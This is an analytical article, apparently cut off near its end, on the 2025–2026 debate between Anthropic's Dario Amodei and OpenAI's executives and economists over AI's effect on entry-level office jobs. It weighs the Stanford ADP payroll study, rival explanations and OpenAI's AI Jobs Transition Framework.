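# OpenAI's economists and the 2025 debate over AI and entry-level white-collar jobs

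## Amodei's warning and OpenAI's answer in 2025

Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have publicly disagreed about how their products will affect office work, especially entry-level jobs. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice-president of research before starting Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate a large share of entry-level office jobs within a few years. OpenAI's executives and economists have answered that they see no sign of this and that a job can survive the automation of many of its tasks. Much of the confusion comes from treating claims about today's labour market as replies to predictions about 2030.

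### The warning

In an interview published on 28 May 2025 in *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the news site Axios, Amodei said that within one to five years half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear because of AI, and that unemployment could reach 10–20%. He said he was speaking publicly because the makers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and he thought most workers had no idea this was coming. He had spent the same day on stage promoting Claude's abilities, and he acknowledged the contradiction. He suggested a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models to the government for redistribution.

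Axios described the sequence that Amodei and others feared, in which firms would see the savings, stop opening new posts, stop filling vacancies, and then replace their remaining workers with agents, AI systems that carry out whole pieces of work on their own. Axios expected this to happen gradually at first and then suddenly.

Amodei's evidence was mostly the trend in what AI models could do. But Anthropic's own usage data at the time showed people using AI more for augmentation (helping a worker do a task) than for automation (doing the task in the worker's place). Amodei expected automation to overtake augmentation within a couple of years or less. Axios also cited recent layoffs, including 6,000 people at Microsoft, about 3% of its staff, and 500 at the security firm CrowdStrike, or 5%. These cuts at individual firms were far smaller than the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs,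 and firms cut staff for many reasons.

The forecast combines several things that economists measure separately. The first is AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. If AI could perform or speed up six of a paralegal's ten tasks, the occupation is 60% exposed, whether or not any law firm has laid off a paralegal. Exposure measures capability, and OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, states that it does not treat exposure as a forecast of displacement.

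Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and daily work, takes time after the technology exists because a firm has to buy the tool, learn to trust it with real work, train people and rearrange who does what.

Amodei's unemployment forecast concerns aggregate data, meaning figures that cover the whole labour market or a whole occupation and are not split by both age and exposure to AI. People in their early twenties in highly exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so their employment could fall sharply while the national unemployment rate hardly moved. Half of entry-level office jobs could also vanish, as in his forecast, without unemployment reaching 10%, if the people who would have held them found other work or stayed in education.

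### OpenAI's economics team

OpenAI had employed a chief economist for seven months when Amodei spoke. OpenAI (2024) announced Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji's appointment on 22 October 2024. Chatterji, a professor of business and public policy at Duke University, had coordinated the Biden White House's semiconductor programme and served as chief economist of the Commerce Department. His brief covered AI's effects on growth and job creation, longer-term labour market trends, and ways to help workers use the technology.

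When OpenAI appointed Chatterji, it already had an economic research team under Pamela Mishkin. Until recently, the team had been part of AGI Readiness, a group that advised the company on preparing for artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, resigned the day after Chatterji's appointment. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that the economists would move under Chatterji and the rest of his staff would go to other teams. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, speculated that losing the economists may have been a last straw for Brundage, but Brundage's own post does not mention this. Brundage expressed more worry about AI's effect on work than OpenAI later did in public. He expected a period in which tasks that people can do remotely would be easier to automate than others, and he feared for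 people who badly wanted work.

### The exchange at Hard Fork Live

OpenAI's best-known answer came on 24 June 2025 from Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer. They appeared without an economist at a live taping of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, before about 700 people in San Francisco. The hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, asked them whether they agreed with Amodei's forecast.

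In the Hard Fork recording, Lightcap said of Amodei's warning, "We have no evidence of this." He added that he hoped Amodei, as a scientist, would take an evidence-based approach. Citing OpenAI's dealings with its customers, Lightcap said the company worked with "every business under the sun" and had yet to see any of them "wholesale replacing entry-level jobs".

Lightcap's observation is narrower than it sounds. A firm that hires six graduates where it used to hire ten has replaced nobody, and in the sequence Axios described, this happens first. A software supplier has no particular reason to hear about it. Lightcap gave no count of customers, no survey and no hiring figures, so his remark is weak evidence even about June 2025. One of the hosts replied that listeners had written in to say they were junior coders who had just lost their jobs. Those accounts are anecdotal too, but Lightcap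 was unlikely to hear similar ones from his customers.

He also said that 40% of people worked in agriculture in 1900 and 2% do today, and that nobody now thinks it would have made sense to worry about Microsoft Excel. The farm example shows that an economy can absorb enormous job losses in one line of work, but those losses were spread over more than a century, while Amodei predicted losses within five years.

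Later in the exchange, Lightcap said companies were really concerned about employees who had done routine work for 30 years and would not take up the new tools, while those in their twenties had already mastered them. Payroll records can test this claim, and the Stanford payroll study of August 2025 soon gave reason to doubt it. The claim also fits awkwardly with his answer a few minutes earlier, when he was asked what superintelligence would mean for business. He described one determined person starting a company with billions of dollars in revenue, with the work of salespeople, engineers and accountants built into the system, but did not say what would happen to the people who do those jobs now.

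Altman conceded much more than Lightcap. He said that some jobs would disappear, perhaps whole categories of them, and that each loss would be "extremely painful" for the person who lost the job, even where society gained. He thought the change would come faster than earlier technological changes. But he expected more and better jobs overall, because people never seem to run out of things to want. He expected entry-level workers to do best of all, because they were the most fluent with the tools and the most ready to think in new ways.

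His example was software. He said companies that had expected to need fewer programmers were finding that they wanted more, and he imagined one of them making a hundred times as much product with ten times as many people, for thirty times the money. The numbers were off the cuff, but they show how much demand would have to grow for his argument to hold. Thirty times the revenue on a hundred times the product means the price has fallen by 70% and customers have responded by buying a hundred times as much. Demand for some software may grow that much when prices fall, but it is hard to think of many accounting or legal services for which it would.

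Altman answered Amodei's timetable with an argument about diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through society. He said the idea that half of jobs would be gone in one, two or five years was "not how society really works", even if the technology were ready, because society has a great deal of inertia. (Amodei had said half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs, a much smaller number.) Newton's write-up for Platformer, *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, opens by disclosing that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. It attributes the diffusion argument to both Altman and Lightcap. Lightcap had said earlier in the interview that businesses would change gradually, but on jobs he relied on what OpenAI had seen, while Altman argued from inertia.

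The diffusion argument was OpenAI's strongest point about timing. Chatterji developed it in the foreword to *AI at Work*, a set of OpenAI policy proposals from October 2025, where he pointed out that electricity and the internet existed for decades before anyone realised their full potential. He began the same foreword by saying that no technology in history has spread faster than AI, with 800 million people using ChatGPT every week less than three years after its launch. Both claims can be true, because reorganising a department around agents takes much longer than opening a chat window. Much of the early use also seems to have been outside work, since only about a third of the messages in OpenAI's study of consumer use looked work-related.

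But companies can stop hiring before they reorganise, so inertia protects existing employees better than people looking for their first job. Axios reported that chief executives were already discussing whether to pause new job listings until they knew if AI would do the work better, and a manager who merely expects good AI agents next year has a reason not to hire a trainee now.

### Chatterji's account in September

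Chatterji gave a more careful version on 4 September 2025, in a talk that OpenAI posted on its online community, the OpenAI Forum, as *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025). Asked where the disruption would fall, he said the jobs most open to AI can be done remotely and involve little contact with other people. Workers in these jobs use fairly structured material to produce standardised summaries or analyses that call for little judgement. He mentioned telecommunications, retail, IT and call centres.

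That is also a fair description of what many graduates do in their first two years in an office. OpenAI's chief economist and Amodei therefore had similar views on which work AI can do, but they disagreed about what happens to the people who do it.

Chatterji thought it "definitely very likely" that AI would create jobs nobody could foresee, as the internet had. He joked that a parent in 1990 would not have understood a child who wanted to be an influencer. He could already describe some of the new work. People would supervise agents, coordinate them and check their output, and lawyers would have to work out which transactions an agent may complete. He rejected the idea that each agent replaces one person, arguing that the amount of code the world has to write is not fixed. He noted that the consulting firm McKinsey had created many agents and had somewhat fewer staff than during the pandemic,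 but was hiring a lot.

He hedged this more than the executives had in June. Moving people from exposed work into new tasks was his "hope", and he said it would fail without a concerted effort by individuals, employers and government. He said economists tend to look at backward-looking data and "the forecasting thing is pretty difficult", so he advised people to acquire broad skills. That difficulty applies just as much to his own confidence about new jobs, since both men were forecasting, he from historical analogy and Amodei from the progress of the models.

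Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced two schemes that day to go with the advice: a jobs platform to match employers with workers who know how to use AI, and certificates for different levels of skill. Simo (2025), in *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, committed the company to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030, with Walmart among the first partners. She wrote that "we can't eliminate" AI's disruption, and admitted that retraining programmes have not always led to better jobs or higher wages. She argued that OpenAI would do better because employers would help decide what to teach.

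OpenAI has since launched its first certification courses, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Launch AI-Powered Jobs Platform in 2026* gave 2026 as the launch year for the jobs platform. The courses succeed if the people who complete them get jobs they would otherwise have missed, and the number of certificates issued will show little about that. A certificate in using AI does little for a graduate if firms have stopped hiring at entry level.

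### What each side would have had to show

Lightcap spoke 27 days after Axios published the forecast. The earliest date in it was still eleven months away, and the latest was May 2030. If half of the jobs disappeared evenly over five years, 10% would go each year. Less than 1% would have gone by the time he spoke, and no supplier would have noticed. If the losses came late and suddenly, as Axios expected, there would be little sign of them at first whether Amodei was right or wrong. Either way, "no evidence of this" was a fair description of June 2025 but had almost no bearing on whether the forecast would come true by 2030.

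The absence of visible job losses becomes stronger evidence against the forecast as time passes. If the losses were spread evenly, about 15% of these jobs would be gone by December 2026, which would be hard to miss in data on young office workers. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, a finding that Fortune (2026) described as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. It is in tension with a steady rise in unemployment towards 10 or 20%, but strictly not with a late and sudden one. Amodei repeated the forecast in a January 2026 essay, again giving a span of one to five years (Fortune, 2026). Counted from that essay, the forecast runs to January 2031. If each repetition restarts the period, the forecast will never reach its deadline.

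The forecast itself was not evidence either. Amodei said that AI "could" do this, but he gave no probability and did not define an entry-level white-collar job, so even a healthy graduate market in 2030 would not quite prove him wrong. To make the case, he needed to show that models would soon do most of the work in these jobs reliably, and that firms would hand it over within five years. He also needed a reason to think that firms would cut staff rather than increase output and, for the unemployment figure, that displaced workers would not find other work quickly. The progress of the models is relevant to the first of these points. He supported the others with his own judgement and with the question "what if they're right?", which he put to people who thought he was hyping his product.

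OpenAI only had to disprove one step in that argument, and it was unusually well placed to try. It could have measured diffusion by publishing how many of its business customers let AI complete whole pieces of work without a person, and how fast that number was growing. Instead, that autumn it published an analysis of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, along with other studies of use and capability, from which Chatterji concluded that AI was so far "more enabler than replacer". Finding out who was never hired requires payroll records split by both age and exposure to AI, because chatbot conversations only show what people who have jobs ask for. In June 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had presented such records.

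## What the data showed about young workers

In August 2025, two months after the Hard Fork interview, Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen released payroll evidence of a kind neither company had presented. They broke down American employment by both age and AI exposure, and issued revisions in November 2025 and August 2026. In the latest version, they found a large gap between young workers in exposed jobs and other young workers, but no widespread job loss across the economy. OpenAI's chief economist has talked mainly about the economy as a whole.

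### How the Stanford study works

The records come from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, whose clients employ more than 25 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) kept only firms with records for every month since January 2021, so that a client joining or leaving ADP would not be counted as hiring or firing. They also dropped part-time staff. That left 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 early-career workers aged 22 to 25. The government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, covers about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages, too few to track 24-year-olds in one occupation.

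ADP assigns each job title to a standard occupation, and the Stanford economists sorted these occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. They took the exposure scores from a paper co-written by Pamela Mishkin, who ran OpenAI's economic research before Chatterji arrived. Mishkin and her co-authors had GPT-4 rate how susceptible each task in an occupation was to a language model, and checked its ratings against human ones. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed.

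The researchers grouped occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. For each age group, they set employment in each fifth to 1 in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and followed it month by month. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell in the more exposed occupations and grew in the others. Among older workers, the trends differed much less across the fifths.

The firms could be causing this rather than the work. If young people in exposed jobs happen to cluster in companies that had a bad 2023, their employment will fall whatever AI does. To deal with that, the authors compared exposure groups inside the same firm in the same month. Leaving out some notation, they estimated this equation separately for each age group:

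log(expected employment) = α(firm, exposure group) + β(firm, month) + γ(exposure group, month)

Here α is the firm's normal number of workers in that exposure group, β is the effect of anything that hits the whole firm that month, and γ is the remaining change for that group. If a firm halves its young staff across the board, β captures the whole drop and γ stays at zero. If it keeps its young warehouse workers but halves its junior programmers, γ for the exposed group is negative. The method cannot control for a shock that hits junior programmers at every firm for some reason other than AI.

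"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" also examined whether the kind of AI use mattered, using data from Amodei's company, Anthropic, which classifies conversations with Claude as automation or augmentation. Employment of early-career workers fell in occupations where automation made up a large share of use, but not in the same way where augmentation did.

In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) included both kinds of use and total use in one regression. One standard deviation more automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower at 26 to 30, with the gap continuing to shrink at older ages. This age pattern is their most direct evidence that AI is involved. But the usage data come from conversations with one company's chatbot, which are a rough guide to what employers do with AI.

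### The three headline figures

| Version | Data up to | Relative employment decline, ages 22–25 | What the authors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Exposed and less exposed jobs, controlling for firm-level shocks |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | The same |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | The two most exposed fifths with the other three, without controls |

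The last of these figures, 19%, measures something different from the earlier ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of early-career workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were about 89 in the exposed group and 110 in the other at the end. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, exposed employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months, not the six points found by subtracting the earlier 13% figure from 19%.

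Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices. That is a fair reason, but the within-firm result had also become less certain. For the new version, they improved the matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes from workers' own histories. When they applied the August 2025 rules to the new data, the decline in the most exposed fifth was 5.3 log points (a log point is roughly one percent), compared with 11.7 in the original release. That smaller decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The decline in the second most exposed fifth was still 12.8 log points. The 19% therefore describes what happened on these firms' payrolls, but the evidence for a decline within firms, after accounting for how each firm was doing overall, is weaker than it looked in November 2025.

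The authors also separated hiring from departures. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. A decline caused by reduced hiring is consistent with Lightcap's statement in June 2025 that he had "no evidence" of customers replacing entry-level staff wholesale.

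The ADP records offer less support for Lightcap's claim that companies worried about long-serving staff rather than people in their twenties. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10%.

### Chatterji in Sintra and the figures for the whole economy

On 30 June 2026 Chatterji spoke at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*, he said people came to him anxious about jobs "regardless of what the data is showing". US unemployment was below 5%, and Europe had no unemployment that economists could attribute to AI. He granted that this was no comfort to a recent graduate who could not find a job. He cited software development as a field where many people had predicted a large fall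 in jobs that had not happened. According to The Standard, which relayed a Bloomberg report, he added that a task's exposure to AI does not mean AI will replace it.

The Stanford authors agree with him about total employment, which grew by about 6% in their sample between November 2022 and June 2026. Among workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4%. The title of the summary they published with the revision begins "No Widespread Displacement".

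The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, reached a similar conclusion by tracking the share of workers in each kind of job. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they reported broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later Yale report, which Fortune covered in February 2026, said the picture "largely reflects stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists another Yale analysis from 2026, which allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and also found no relationship between AI exposure and aggregate employment.

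The occupational mix is a good test for mass displacement but a poor one for a hiring freeze among the young. If an accounting firm hires a 45-year-old instead of the graduate it would once have hired, the number of accountants stays the same. Unemployment, which Peter McCrory of Anthropic also relied on, has the same weakness.

In May 2026, PYMNTS reported, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong", having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. His claim is about the group the Stanford economists study, so low national unemployment cannot show whether he was right. The ADP figures are consistent with his claim only if he had expected a considerably larger fall than 11%.

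Neither Chatterji nor anyone on his team appears to have answered the Stanford study directly. In his OpenAI Forum talk in September 2025, days after the study's release, he praised recent papers on the subject without naming them. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* comes closest to a criticism, with a general remark that exposure alone is "too blunt a measure" to predict near-term disruption. The Stanford lab seems to partly agree, since it says its exposure measures do not account for how demand responds when AI makes something cheaper, and it plans to try OpenAI's framework as an alternative.

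### How a large fall can disappear in the total

In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*. About 44% of the young women and 32% of the young men worked in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. If the age group had equal numbers of men and women, 38% of it worked in these occupations, or about 2.8% of all workers in the sample.

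If employment in that group fell by 16%, total employment would drop by 0.45%, or between four and five jobs per 1,000. If half of the people who lost those jobs found other work, the drop would be a little over 0.2%. Even if all of them were still looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. The example also overstates the effect, because it treats a relative decline as an absolute one.

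The effect in the actual figures is even smaller. About 57% of early-career workers were in the two most exposed fifths of jobs in November 2022, so the 11% fall there reduced the age group's employment by about 6%. Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of this loss, leaving 1.9% fewer 22- to 25-year-olds employed. This age group was 7.4% of the sample, so the net loss was about 0.14% of total employment, which grew by 6% over the same period.

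A low unemployment rate has almost no bearing on whether entry-level hiring in exposed occupations has fallen, so Chatterji, writing about unemployment, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, writing about 23-year-olds, can both be right.

Software development, the example Chatterji chose, has the same split. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by September 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. In the July 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard, the decline is still large among the youngest developers and modest in the next-youngest groups, while employment of older developers has grown.

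Employment among developers of all ages fell only 0.3% between 2023 and 2025, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), citing the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. This figure comes from a different source and period than the ADP series, so the two can't be compared exactly, but they are compatible. If 8% of developers were aged 22 to 25 (an illustrative share), a 20% fall among them would reduce the total by 1.6%, and growth of less than 2% among older developers would offset it.

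The figures also depend on which job title is counted. IntuitionLabs reports a 27.5% fall over the same two years for "programmers", a separate category whose work involves less design. Chatterji's remark that development jobs had not shrunk as much as people expected holds for developers as a whole, but a computer science graduate would want to know about the youngest developers, and perhaps about programmers.

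### Timing and interest rates

None of this establishes that AI caused the gap. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, made the main case against AI as the cause in January 2026. Google sells AI and, like OpenAI, has a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, but their argument rests mostly on dates that anyone can check.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found in *Looking for the Ladder* that online job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November. In March 2022, the Federal Reserve had begun its steepest run of interest rate rises in forty years. Almost half of the fall in the number of young developers and customer service staff had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for large companies. For AI to have caused this early fall, firms would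 have had to reorganise around an unreliable chatbot within months. Iscenko and Curto Millet thought it more likely that higher borrowing costs had hit the sectors where exposed jobs cluster, such as finance, information and professional services.

They also had an explanation for why the damage appeared only among the young. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, employment at ages 22 to 25 drops by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Older age groups stay level because younger colleagues keep ageing into them. A general hiring freeze can look like one aimed at graduates. Consistent with this, they found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel.

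The Stanford authors replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates, they found that the most AI-exposed jobs tend to be less sensitive to rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. They also split occupations into a more rate-sensitive half and a less rate-sensitive half, and found that young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both.

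When the researchers controlled for each firm's overall employment, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they accepted that the earlier fall was probably due at least partly to other causes. This is a considerable concession, because readers who see a chart that starts in November 2022 may attribute the whole decline to ChatGPT. The later date also makes AI a more plausible cause, since by 2024 firms had had time to buy and test the tools.

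The interest rate evidence is less solid than it first appears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the August 2026 revision that the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries. The estimates may therefore miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

The better argument against the interest rate explanation is that the gap kept growing through June 2026, long after rates had peaked and started to fall. Even this is not decisive, because a lasting cut in graduate hiring in 2022 would keep shrinking a four-year age group until about 2026, as the larger intakes from earlier years aged out of it. But anyone who blames interest rates would still have to explain why hiring in exposed jobs stayed low after borrowing became cheaper, and Iscenko and Curto Millet, writing in January, did not explain this.

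### Other reasons for doubt, and other data

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation than interest rates. Without controls, early-career employment grew by about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points, and in an alternative sample it was 6 points and no longer statistically significant. The payroll records can't be used to distinguish between two possible explanations. Recent graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or they may be struggling because AI is good at what universities teach, in which case the control removes part of the effect of AI.

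The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that unemployment has risen over three years among young people without degrees as well as among graduates. AI does not obviously explain the rise among those without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. A weak job market for all young workers would produce both increases, but it would not by itself produce the gap between exposed and unexposed young workers, which the Stanford researchers also found in occupations that employ few graduates.

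ADP's clients tend to be larger than American employers as a whole, and its sample has a higher share of people in exposed occupations than the country does. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 percentage points, and could have been zero. The comparable ADP figure was 13 points. Nearly all of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services they almost match, at 21 and 23 points. Those sectors are the closest to what Amodei meant by white-collar work, so the national survey supports OpenAI's position less than the survey's overall figure suggests.

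Studies that compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not offer a more direct test, but their results so far conflict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises two of them. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to others. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern but no connection with whether an employer encouraged the use of AI. If firms that do not encourage AI use cut junior jobs just as much, AI is probably not the main reason, at least in Denmark. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups.

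*Graduating into Disruption* (September 2026), a later working paper from the US Census Bureau, looks at graduates by field of study. It reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The Stanford authors had found little change in base pay, but they compared salaries within groups of similarly exposed jobs. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop counts as employed and so does not raise the national unemployment rate.

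## Why OpenAI's economists say exposed jobs need not disappear

In July 2025, a few weeks after the Hard Fork interview and before the Stanford study came out, Lightcap and Chatterji explained on OpenAI's own podcast why they expected people to keep working in jobs that AI can largely do. Chatterji argued that AI can complement workers, making them more productive or more in demand, as well as replace some of them. Once code and slide decks are cheap to produce, he said, judgement and the ability to deal with people will be worth more. He mentioned the economist David Deming's finding that people who lead teams well also lead AI agents well.

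Lightcap asked whether cutting the price of good legal advice by a factor of a hundred might raise demand for legal services a thousandfold, and whether the same might happen in healthcare, education and software. His evidence was that when OpenAI cuts the price of a model, demand for it rises disproportionately. But that is evidence about demand for AI, and some of the extra use could come from firms giving AI the work they used to pay people for, which would suggest that AI is replacing workers.

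### How much demand would have to grow

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. For large price changes it works as a power: if the price falls to a hundredth and the elasticity is e, the quantity rises 100^e times. Lightcap's thousandfold increase requires 100^e = 1,000, so e = 1.5. Total spending on legal services would then be ten times what it was. (Altman's off-the-cuff software figures at Hard Fork imply an elasticity of about 3.8.)

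Employment also depends on how much labour each unit takes. Suppose AI halves the labour in each contract a law firm drafts, and the price halves too. Customers buy 2^e times as many contracts, so

employment afterwards = employment before × 0.5 × 2^e

| Elasticity | Contracts sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |

The firm hires if elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Farming, which Lightcap brought up both on the podcast and at Hard Fork, is an example of elasticity below 1. Food became much cheaper to produce, but people did not eat enough extra food to keep 40% of the workforce on farms.

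The formula assumes that the price falls by the same percentage as the labour needed per unit. If wages are half of the firm's costs, halving the labour cuts the price by a quarter, and employment falls by 23% at an elasticity of 1.5. Employment would hold steady at an elasticity of about 2.4. Halving the labour is also a bigger change than most studies have found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the usual productivity gain in workplace experiments at 15–30%. If firms fully passed on a 25% gain in lower prices, employment would fall by 11% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 12% at 1.5.

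The most important assumption is that people still do the remaining work. Suppose 100 lawyers used to draft 100 contracts a week, and at an elasticity of 1.5 customers now want 283. If lawyers work on all of them with AI's help, the firm needs 141 lawyers. If AI drafts every additional contract alone, the firm needs 50 lawyers, and a higher elasticity does not raise that number. If AI drafts half of the additional contracts alone, the firm needs 96, slightly fewer than it started with.

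*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI can fill new posts as well as old ones. At an elasticity of 1.5, as in Lightcap's example, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and more of the job loss comes from reduced hiring than from layoffs. The rise nearly vanishes at elasticities of 4 and 8, because firms grow enough to take on both AI and people. These results depend on one model's settings, but they show that an elasticity above 1 protects jobs much less once AI competes for the new work.

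The optimistic case is widely known as the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sets two conditions for it: demand for an occupation's work must be price-elastic, and technology must be a poor substitute for the workers. Chatterji gave a reason on the podcast to expect the second condition to hold. Cheap advice would bring in customers who had never used a lawyer or a financial adviser, and some would come back with harder problems, such as a second property to manage. His argument holds as long as AI handles those harder problems badly.

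### The AI Jobs Transition Framework

In April 2026 Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist on Chatterji's team, turned these arguments into a model, which OpenAI published as the AI Jobs Transition Framework. It covers 921 occupations and about 148 million US jobs, and combines four measures.

- **AI capability.** Richmond calculated each occupation's exposure from the same task ratings as the Stanford economists and weighted each task by the time it takes.
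- **The need for a human.** OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 judged whether each occupation requires a person for physical, legal or relational reasons. Court reporters are among the most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most US jurisdictions a human has to certify the transcript. A customer's general preference for talking to a person does not count.
- **Demand.** GPT-5.4 also estimated how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy over two to three years if its price fell by 10%.
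- **Actual use.** Richmond matched work-related conversations on consumer ChatGPT accounts from the second half of 2025 to occupational tasks, mainly to check the other measures.

Richmond (2026), in *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*, spelled out the sorting order. Occupations below an exposure cut-off go into the group with less immediate change. For the others, the model estimates what a 10% productivity gain on exposed tasks would do to employment, adding the labour saved to the labour needed for extra output. If the result is positive, the job grows with AI. If it is not, the job reorganises when it needs a human and faces higher automation risk when it does not. (Some jobs with very small estimated losses also go into the reorganising group.)

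Software developers show how much a job's classification can depend on the estimate of demand. Richmond named only two of their tasks as less exposed, training users and meeting management, and noted that AI can now do some of that too, so they are well past the exposure cut-off. GPT-5.4 rated demand for their output among the most elastic, which points to growth, and in that case the classification does not depend on whether the job needs a human. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) listed developers among the jobs that could expand. Nine days later, OpenAI's summary called them a plausible example of jobs that will reorganise, where demand does not grow enough to absorb the savings.

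Chatterji defended the growth case to Axios with his earlier point that demand for code is not fixed: "Now I'm writing code, you're writing code". But the people in his example, an economist and a reporter, are not software developers. Chin and Richmond (2026) found in *Work at the Frontier* that engineering tasks made up 7.4% of the work messages that people in other occupations sent to ChatGPT. Evidently, people who would once have asked a developer are meeting some of the new demand for software themselves.

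OpenAI's summary also places lawyers in the reorganising group. If that is right, Lightcap's thousandfold increase in demand for legal services will not happen, at least within the two or three years the model covers.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Share of EU jobs | Work time AI could affect (US) | Work time matched to ChatGPT use (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 14% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
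| Will reorganise | 24% | 27% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 47% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

The 18% at higher risk includes data-entry clerks, telemarketers and some bookkeepers. OpenAI stresses that this risk is relative and short-term, and that none of the shares is a forecast of job losses. But the results are less reassuring than the company's emphasis on redesign suggests. About 54% of US jobs pass the exposure cut-off, and more than three-quarters of those are in the two groups where Richmond did not expect demand to make up for the labour saved. Occupations labelled "reorganise" survive, but possibly with fewer workers.

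The European version, published in June 2026, uses new estimates of demand and the need for humans in 2,609 occupations. Europe has a smaller share of jobs at higher risk, which Richmond attributes to more people working in manufacturing, skilled trades, care and public services. Germany, Greece and Italy have the largest shares of jobs at higher risk, while Luxembourg, Sweden and the Netherlands have the largest shares of jobs that may grow. The median elasticity of demand is about 0.7, which would cut employment in the law firm example by 19% even if people did all the remaining work.

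### Where the demand estimates come from

GPT-5.4 produced these elasticities from written descriptions of each occupation, not from observed market behavior (an appendix to the US report names a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini). OpenAI calls elasticity the "least directly observed" part of the framework and describes the values as rough approximations.

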